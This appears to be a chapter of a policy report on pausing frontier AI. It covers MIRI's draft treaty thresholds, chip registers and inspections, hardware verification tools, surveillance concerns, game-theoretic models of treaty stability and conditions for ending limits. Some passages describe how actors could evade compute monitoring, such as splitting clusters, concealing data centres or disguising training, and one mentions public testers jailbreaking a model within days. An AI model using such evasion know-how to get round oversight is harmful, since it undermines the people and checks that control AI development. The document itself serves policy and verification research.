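In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a verifiable ban in fifteen articles with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The ban would last until superintelligence could be developed safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would govern it through a council that acts only when both agree, and a technical body would coordinate the monitoring. Other countries could join.

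The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and needs permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
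| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is so strict that developers could not repeat the training run for V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 and trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce these rules, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies could keep clusters above this limit only in declared facilities open to inspectors. Each government would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Even broken chips would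 stay on the register until officials had certified their destruction.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries would normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

At the declared facilities, inspectors would use tamper-proof cameras and measure power use and data traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had reported it truthfully. If they still could not rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

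If a country suspected a secret site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. A serious weakness of the draft is that the council acts by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Each could still watch the other with satellites and spies, and a veto would look suspicious, but a country with something to hide might prefer suspicion to an inspection.

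Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding ways to train better models with less computing power. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage a project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Such threats might deter a small country, but carrying one out against the United States or China could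 start a war between nuclear powers. A member could leave the agreement after 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters.

Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the plan was technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that advances in AI could undermine it. They judged that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors would mainly have to detect training. That assumption already looks weaker, because models now do a growing share of the research. Inspectors would therefore also have to check what existing models are working on, which is harder and more intrusive.

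### From FLOP to chips and days

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a developer gets 40% of this, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP then takes 10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 billion chip-seconds. Dividing by the number of chips gives the length of the run:

| Chips | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
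|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The main duties in California's SB 53 begin at the size in the last column. The middle column shows the reason for the draft's limit of 16 chips. A hobbyist could reach the monitored level in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 7.3 days and 2 years, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed.

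These times would shrink if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, and 16 chips could train it in 201 days. Someone evading the limit could wait two years before starting and finish in about two and a half years instead of five. After four years, the same 16 chips would need about three weeks.

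The technical body could respond by lowering the thresholds, but then inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. This is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips. The threefold figure is also only an average. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that set a maximum for training runs, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. At the rate assumed above, a cheat would need about 80 chips to reach the lowest maximum within a year and about 80,000 to reach the highest. A lower limit leaves a wider safety margin, but it requires inspectors to look for a cluster of chips small enough to fit in a shipping container.

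### Finding chips that somebody has hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, think that inspectors could monitor declared chips, and could track new ones because few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them, and three firms supply the special memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden chips that already exist are the problem most likely to defeat an agreement.

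The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but matched only 15% of the total to the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large chillers or cooling towers for its size. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The detection threshold of about 10,000 chips is based on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may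 do better. But the test did not include data centres whose owners were trying to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with as many as 100,000 chips.

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore go undetected by satellites and finish a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Inspectors would need sales records, informants and searches to enforce MIRI's limit. But the same cluster would take eight years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an agreement could hold back the largest projects even if it missed some small ones. This protection would weaken if research made training more efficient. After three more years of threefold annual improvements, the cluster could match the results of that eight-year run in about three and a half months.

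A cheat could also split the chips into 63 groups of 16. Each group would be small enough to escape registration, yet together they would have slightly more computing power than the 1,000-chip cluster. The draft forbids owners to connect such groups for a shared task, but start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

### Which tools exist

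Policy papers often discuss a visit by an inspector and an off-switch inside a chip as if both were ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such tools by how close engineers are to making them work. The main ones fall into four groups:

| Readiness | Tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections, cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, export controls | Patchy coverage; power use alone does not reveal what the chips are doing |
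| Buildable with ordinary engineering | Location checks by signal timing, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers | A location says nothing about use; customers can divide work among providers |
| Proposed, with years of development ahead | Meters and off-switches inside chips, mathematical proof of what a training run did | No version yet that could withstand a hostile government |
| Speculative | Training that starts only when several governments approve it with digital keys | No prototype, and no plan for a government that fails to respond |

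Location checks are the most advanced of the tools that involve the chip. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with the chip's secret key, and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

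A meter inside the chip would count the chip's operations and subtract them from an allowance. When the allowance ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until an authority sent a new digitally signed licence. One design would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, so an owner who controls the chip's software could probably falsify the readings.

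With proof of training, a developer would regularly save copies of the model during training and record which data it was trained on next. An inspector could start from one saved copy, repeat a short part of the training and check that the result matches the next copy. Researchers have not yet found an efficient version that they can prove secure.

Each country would also have reason to distrust monitoring equipment made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster that doesn't depend on a processor both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to compare these records with the operator's account of the work.

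Simpler monitoring software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody tried to fool it. Suppose it examines 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are prohibited training, and is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. It would catch 95 of the prohibited jobs and wrongly flag 495 legal ones, so only about one in six flagged jobs would be prohibited. Inspectors could use such software to decide where to look, but not to prove a violation.

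Ansari cites estimates that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop meters, and that the meters would take another 4 years to become widespread. MIRI's team thinks that once the technology is ready, engineers could add it to existing chips in one or two years. On either estimate, meters would arrive after 2027, which is too late if the AI Futures Project's timeline is right. An agreement in the next two years would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, power measurements and switching chips off, so making those methods faster and harder to fool is more urgent than their simple technology might suggest.

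Ansari also argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough that tampering leaves traces, as it does with the seals that international inspectors put on nuclear equipment.

### Checking what researchers do

Chip controls are poorly suited to catching research ideas at an early stage. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100s to work out about half of the methods. MIRI's draft would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring.

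Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, however, so researchers eventually need bigger clusters. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the training code on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a new method, but could not use it on the world's largest clusters without showing it to inspectors.

Scher lists 28 methods in all. Some of the most important differ widely in readiness and in what they would reveal about people:

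| Method | Readiness | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Protected channels, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | Ready | Low, since people choose to come forward |
| Signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way | Ready, but weak against a skilled cheat | Low |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Ready | Moderate; a hostile government could use them to intimidate |
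| Intelligence gathering | Ready | High; agents may read messages, follow payments and question friends |
| AI review of a company's code and documents | Needs proof that every file went through an honest reviewer | Moderate, if inspectors see only suspected violations |
| Monitoring software on researchers' work devices | Common in companies, but not under foreign inspectors | High |
| Screening what people ask AI models to do | Companies already do this; proving full coverage to outsiders is hard | High, because it reaches ordinary users |

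Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective at finding secret projects. For known companies, Scher prefers automated reviews of code and model activity, which can involve a human only when something looks wrong. Financial rewards could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

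Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, which is a fairly small number to watch. Most would probably obey a law against it, and investors would avoid an illegal field. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

All this becomes less useful as AI takes over the research. A secret project that needs 200 experts has 200 potential informants, but with capable models it might need only a few technicians. Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem for this reason. Governments could therefore verify a research ban more easily before AI can do the work of the best human researchers than afterwards.

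### Would enforcement require a surveillance state?

Max Hodak objects that Hendrycks's pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (quoted by Constantin), and the verification literature itself makes this objection easy to support. To be certain that nobody is training a banned model, officials would have to know where the chips are, what they are computing and what the leading researchers are doing. Chips have many legitimate uses, so officials would also see much innocent activity. As training became cheaper, they would have to watch smaller and smaller machines. A government could use the same powers against journalists, business rivals or political opponents.

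Defenders of verification reply that monitoring can be narrow. Under MIRI's draft, a person with a gaming computer would not have to register anything. Governments already accept permanent inspectors in dangerous or sensitive industries, and the United States has stationed them at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Automated tools could report violations without revealing the rest of a company's work. Scher suggests an international judge could approve searches.

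Scher and colleagues add that continuing AI development as it is now threatens freedom too. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply will persuade people who think such a machine is both possible and near. Anyone who doubts either point would see surveillance as a definite harm, accepted to prevent a tyranny that is only speculative.

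Home computers are the most difficult part of the objection. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring them would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They present the research ban as a way to avoid it, since training would still need more computing power than a home computer has if nobody improved the methods. In effect, governments would monitor some thousands of researchers instead of everyone. This works only if the ban stops most progress. If secret or accidental discoveries continued, governments would have to choose between wider surveillance and a weaker ban.

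Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against some measures than others. A waiting period for a handful of American companies would need auditors in their offices and access to their computing records, but no surveillance of the public. A worldwide ban lasting decades would need much of what Hodak fears, at least for AI researchers and owners of large clusters. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Anyone designing them has to guard against such misuse from the start, for example by limiting what inspectors can collect and how long they may keep it.

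### Who does the work, and whether governments use it

Hardware engineers and cryptographers design the tools and try to break them. Other researchers search satellite images, building permits and trade records for hidden data centres. Lawyers and former arms inspectors work out what a host country would allow. Employers include MIRI, the Existential Risk Observatory, Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and three American think tanks: RAND, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. University researchers also contribute, such as Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester.

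A newcomer can start with a small unanswered question. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring mistakes other computing for AI training, and no systematic test of whether people could disguise training from the software that detects it. Someone with access to a university cluster could try to produce either one. Publishing a disguise that works might help people evade a limit, so it makes sense to show it to the software's developers first.

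Export controls can be used to test verification before any treaty exists, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) presents them as a trial for future AI agreements. One of its proposals is to ask a foreign customer, at short notice, to send back a randomly chosen chip. A customer who had secretly resold that chip could not return it. The paper rates this method as new and fairly invasive, while it rates comparing a customer's stated purpose with its normal business as more established and hardly invasive.

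The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exporters to have a way of checking whether AI chips have reached forbidden destinations. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. By then, senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill.

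Researchers may have given lawmakers the idea for the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a detailed study of such checks in April 2024, and lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025. But lawmakers could also have got the idea from engineers, officials or Nvidia's competitors. Even if the bill passes, the government may not use location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version from March 2026 that would let the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that smugglers could move chips before an inspection they expected.

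Meetings and downloads show only that officials have noticed a paper. A citation in a committee report or in the explanation of a new rule is better evidence of influence, and so is a contract to build what the paper describes. Unusual details are particularly useful for tracing influence. Many people might independently choose 10²⁴ FLOP as a limit, but if a government text defined a cluster as more than 16 H100-equivalents joined by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, that definition would almost certainly have come from MIRI's draft. There is no public evidence that any government has adopted a clause from that draft.

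A researcher can improve the odds of influencing policy by answering a question officials have already asked. For example, the US Commerce Department once invited comments on limiting the connections between exported chips, and researchers examined whether this was possible. Anyone can then read the published comments and the final rule to compare the researchers' recommendations with what the government did.

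## Research on how long a pause can last and how it should end

Even with reliable inspections, governments would have to decide how long a pause should last and what should end it. Economists and forecasters estimate how soon a rival would overtake a country that stops, and how much warning each side would have if the other cheated. Other researchers work out what conditions should be met before development resumes. Both groups hope to give negotiators terms they could use and to answer the objection that most often stops governments from considering a pause, which is that a rival would overtake them.

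### The fear of being overtaken

The objection is that Chinese companies would carry on, and would pass American companies if those stopped for longer than their lead. China could then use its better models for hacking and weapons, and to speed up its own research, so the United States might never catch up. The danger that led to the pause would remain, because China would be building the same models. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he fears this. In September, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) applied the objection even to Amodei's milder proposal.

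Campaigners reply that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. This reply answers the objection only if China agrees to pause too.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that a slightly better model does not automatically bring military dominance, since factories, energy and allies matter too. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, not to reach artificial general intelligence. But Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for their own purposes,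 and the policy could change if an American pause gave China a chance to take the lead.

Lifland and colleagues argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models. They also think American companies cannot yet keep out foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China the most dangerous models soon after the United States built them. If American companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the American lead could even grow.

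### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China by how much earlier an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found a smaller gap using another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model followed. Anyone quoting such a figure should give its date. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached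 these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the real lead could be longer.

Some reports give the gap in points or per cent, which makes it look smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. In April Rogelberg (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that China had nearly closed the gap in Arena scores, which rank chatbots by relative performance. A percentage is hard to convert into months. In December Kimi scored 8% below the best American model and was three months behind it. On a test where scores rise slowly, a 3% gap could represent a much longer time.

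The lead may also soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a better model's answers).

None of these figures shows how long the lead would last if the United States slowed down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into those that come from its own chips, researchers and data and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. If American companies stopped, China would gain less and less from the second source.

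### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this distinction into an economic model with two countries, a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. In the simplest version:

follower's speed = a + δ × G

Here a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the countries, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning.

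Suppose the follower is six months behind, its own research adds 0.2 months of progress each month, and δ is 13.3%. Its speed is 0.2 + 0.133 × 6, or about 1, so it keeps pace with the leader. Now the leader stops. As the gap closes, the follower has less left to learn. After six months the gap is 1.9 months and the follower's speed has fallen to 0.45. By the end it has only its own research, at a speed of 0.2. The time it takes to catch up is:

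T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

With these numbers T is about 12 months. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six.

This supports, but doesn't confirm, the estimate by Lifland and colleagues that a lead of four to eight months would last about a year. Gan took both the lead and its duration from their estimate and worked backwards to find how much diffusion would make the two consistent. In the full model, where AI speeds up research, diffusion would have to equal 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the real share. If it were 41%, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months.

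In the model, if the leader halved diffusion, for example by preventing distillation and theft, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's example, this takes only about 0.85% of the leader's compute.

But a slowdown can raise the risk of catastrophe even if the leader stays ahead. When both countries race in Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader makes its researchers use older models, much as a waiting period would, the chance rises to 87%. This rule slows the leader most near the end, so the follower draws almost level when the models are most dangerous. If the leader instead limits capability research to 5% of its compute and gives 25% to safety, the chance falls to 41%.

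These results assume that the danger ends when the first country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the other country's project remains dangerous until that country also builds such AI, the older-models rule reduces the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 97%. Opponents of waiting periods therefore can't rely on the 87% figure unless they also defend the original assumption.

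### When both countries gain from an agreement

Gan then considers a pause by both countries. In the example, survival is worth 1 to each country and full strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if both pause or both advance. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance.

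| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It advances secretly and the other responds too late (B) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but monitoring can change them. If one country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of being caught in time, a cheat can expect 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying.

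The agreement can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. When both countries face the same numbers, the condition is:

ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ k

The response window, w, is how many months a country has to respond effectively. Gan measures monitoring by the average number of times a month it would detect a secret programme, and k is the cost of each unit of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most a country would pay for. With k at 27 and w at 12 months, the left side is 0.383 ÷ 12, or 0.032, and the right side is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. The agreement can hold because the left side is smaller.

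### Why the time to respond shrinks

The condition becomes harder to meet as the pause goes on. Neither country improves its models, so the gap stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts in month 12 therefore does research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day, and it reaches the leader's frozen models sooner. The leader needs more frequent detections to catch it in time.

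| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Detections per month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so by month 24 they would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The two sides of the condition are equal when the response window is 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9, and the agreement cannot hold after that.

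If monitoring costs half as much, each country will pay for twice as much of it, and a window of 3.45 months is enough. The agreement can then hold until month 31.8. After that the model no longer applies, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't hold even on the first day. Other changes have these effects:

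| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
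| Development at full speed would take 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

A government could use this table to choose what to prepare. For example, keeping staff and data centres ready to restart could let an agreement last several months longer for each month of delay it avoids.

Inspectors would also have to work faster as the pause went on. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time at the start of the pause but too late in month 12. In this model, an agreement that stopped both countries from adding chips would keep the window at 12 months, because only growing compute shortens it. The agreement would also limit the compute overhang, but it would require persuading chip makers and their governments to give up sales.

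### How far to trust the dates

Month 18.9 should not go into a treaty, because Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and calls the monitoring costs illustrative. The 10%, 20% and 40% risks are also much lower than those in Gan's simulation, where a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. If the countries believed the simulated risks, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower would know this, so monitoring could not deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough for the threat of racing to work, and the agreement could hold from then until month 10.4. If the simulation starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because the countries have less to gain from it.

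The standard for deterrence is also low. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries spent as much on monitoring as they were willing to, they would have only a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time at the start of the pause. Leaders who believed that a successful cheat could dominate them would probably demand much better odds, which the countries in the example could not afford.

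The model may, however, exaggerate how much a follower gains by cheating. It counts the leader as strategically defeated once the follower passes the leader's frozen AI models. Yet in the simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it to do lasting damage, which is close to Bauschard's question.

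The model leaves out several other things that could change the result in either direction. Repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, because each country would have more future benefits to lose by cheating, while false alarms could make it harder. The model includes the cost of inspections but not the military secrets they might expose. It fixes the growth of compute in advance, although a pause might lead companies to buy fewer chips. It also covers only two countries, each acting as a single decision-maker.

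The general pattern is more reliable than the dates. In every variation Gan tried where a country had any time to respond, it had less time after 24 months than at the start. This suggests that inspections should get faster during a pause, and that a stable gap between the countries' models does not prove that an agreement is still safe.

### What should end a limit

Gan takes the planned length of the pause as given. In a July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke asks how participating countries should decide when to relax a limit. Finke assumes that NATO members and China agree to cap training compute and later raise the cap in steps.

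Countries could agree on a limit for different reasons and so disagree later about when it has done its job. Finke discusses the purposes and the possible endings separately, but many of them can be paired:

| Purpose of the limit | What would have to happen before it ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI from escaping human control | Experts agree that safety methods work, for example because researchers can fully explain a capable model's outputs | No agreed test exists |
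| Prevent catastrophic misuse | A capable model withstands attacks by well-paid testers for a set time | Real attackers have more time |
| Prepare for job losses and international disruption | Each government submits a plan in an agreed format | The plans may not work |
| End the race between companies | Countries set up a joint development project under international monitoring | A country whose membership is required could block the ending |
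| Never build AI above a certain level | Nothing; the limit is permanent | It continues even if such AI becomes safe |

The test for misuse shows how hard it is to write a good condition. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have declared the model safe too early.

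Countries could also lift the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. But someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an incident, and a good record with today's models would be weak evidence about stronger ones. A fixed end date is easier to check, but companies could spend the pause preparing to race as soon as it ended.

If a treaty does not specify when or how it ends and gives members no right to leave, international law generally binds them until they all agree to end it, with exceptions such as a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. A limit on AI development could therefore outlast the danger. A government that changed its mind would have to break the treaty or argue that an exception applied, and a government that expected this problem might never sign.

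An exit clause can still lead to disputes. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under a clause that allows withdrawal over extraordinary events, and many members still don't recognise its departure. None of the past treaties Finke examined sets conditions under which its purpose would count as achieved and the treaty would end for everyone.

Finke recommends a limit lasting five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering loss of control, misuse and severe harm to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. The plan follows the 1985 ozone convention, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific cuts, but the AI limit would apply from the start. A weakness is that a country eager to resume could reject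 every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could approve the next phase.

Members could also leave with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. That notice period might be short enough if a country outside the agreement began to build one, but it would be too slow against a member that cheated. If the leader had to wait four months before restarting, Gan's example would support an agreement for only about the first four months of the pause. A treaty would need a separate right to respond at once to a proven violation. A five-year limit is more than three times as long as Gan's 18.9 months, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or larger benefits than Gan assumes.

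### Skills and a first project

Economists and game theorists build the models and check whether a threat or promise is believable. Forecasters publish estimates of leads as ranges that others can later score for accuracy. AI engineers judge whether the models rest on realistic assumptions about, for example, how much a company gains from distillation or how quickly it could restart a halted programme. Lawyers can turn a vague aim such as "until AI is safe" into a condition that an official could apply. Few people have all these skills, so a modeller should find an engineer to criticise the inputs before publishing the results.

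A newcomer can start with a calculation like Raschka's, which needs only public scores and release dates. A useful version would include Chinese models that are not open-weight, use two indexes and be updated every month. If the lag grew after American companies restricted distillation, that would be some evidence of how much China depends on distillation, though new export controls could have the same effect.

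Someone who can program could test Gan's model, which runs on a public web page. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, then checked the output, so a student with similar help could do a lot in a few weeks. It would be most valuable to improve the estimate of one of the model's inputs, especially the share of China's progress that comes from diffusion. A researcher could take one recent Chinese model, list the training methods its developers describe and trace where each was first published. This would miss distillation and stolen methods, but it would give a first estimate of how much they learned from public American research.

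Finke proposes surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks worry them and what would make it safe to continue development. A pilot with 20 researchers in each country could show whether the questions mean the same thing in both languages. Finke expects the answers to conflict at first, but even a few shared conditions would give negotiators a starting point.

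## Working for slower development inside an AI company

The head of an AI company can postpone a training run in one meeting, while governments could take years to agree on a limit. Employees can influence that decision by finding a fault in a model, showing that thieves could steal it, drafting the company's rules on when to stop, or persuading a manager to wait. Their work slows frontier AI only if the head of the company hears the evidence in time and acts on it, and if rivals don't make the same advance anyway.

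*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes progress in safety research and risk evaluation from what it calls capability restraint, which means holding back more powerful models. Most safety jobs involve research or evaluation, which lead to restraint only when someone with the authority to stop a project uses the results.

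### Which jobs can delay a model

| Job | Decision it can affect | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use inside the company | Executives who read the results differently or accept the risk |
| Security engineer | Whether the company can protect a new model from theft well enough to train it | The chief executive |
| Alignment researcher | Whether a model behaves well enough to release or to train further | The head of research or the chief executive |
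| Policy staff | Where the company sets its own thresholds and which laws it supports | The chief executive and the board |
| Risk-report writer | What directors, regulators and the public learn about a model | Executives and lawyers who approve and redact the text |
| Senior manager | How much compute and how many people a project gets, and when it starts | The chief executive |
| Board member | Whether the chief executive stays and, at some companies, whether a launch goes ahead | Other directors, and in practice staff and investors |

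Evaluators have the most influence before the company has announced a launch date. Under OpenAI's published rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can delay the release. Several people therefore consider an evaluator's finding, and they may weigh it against a rival's launch.

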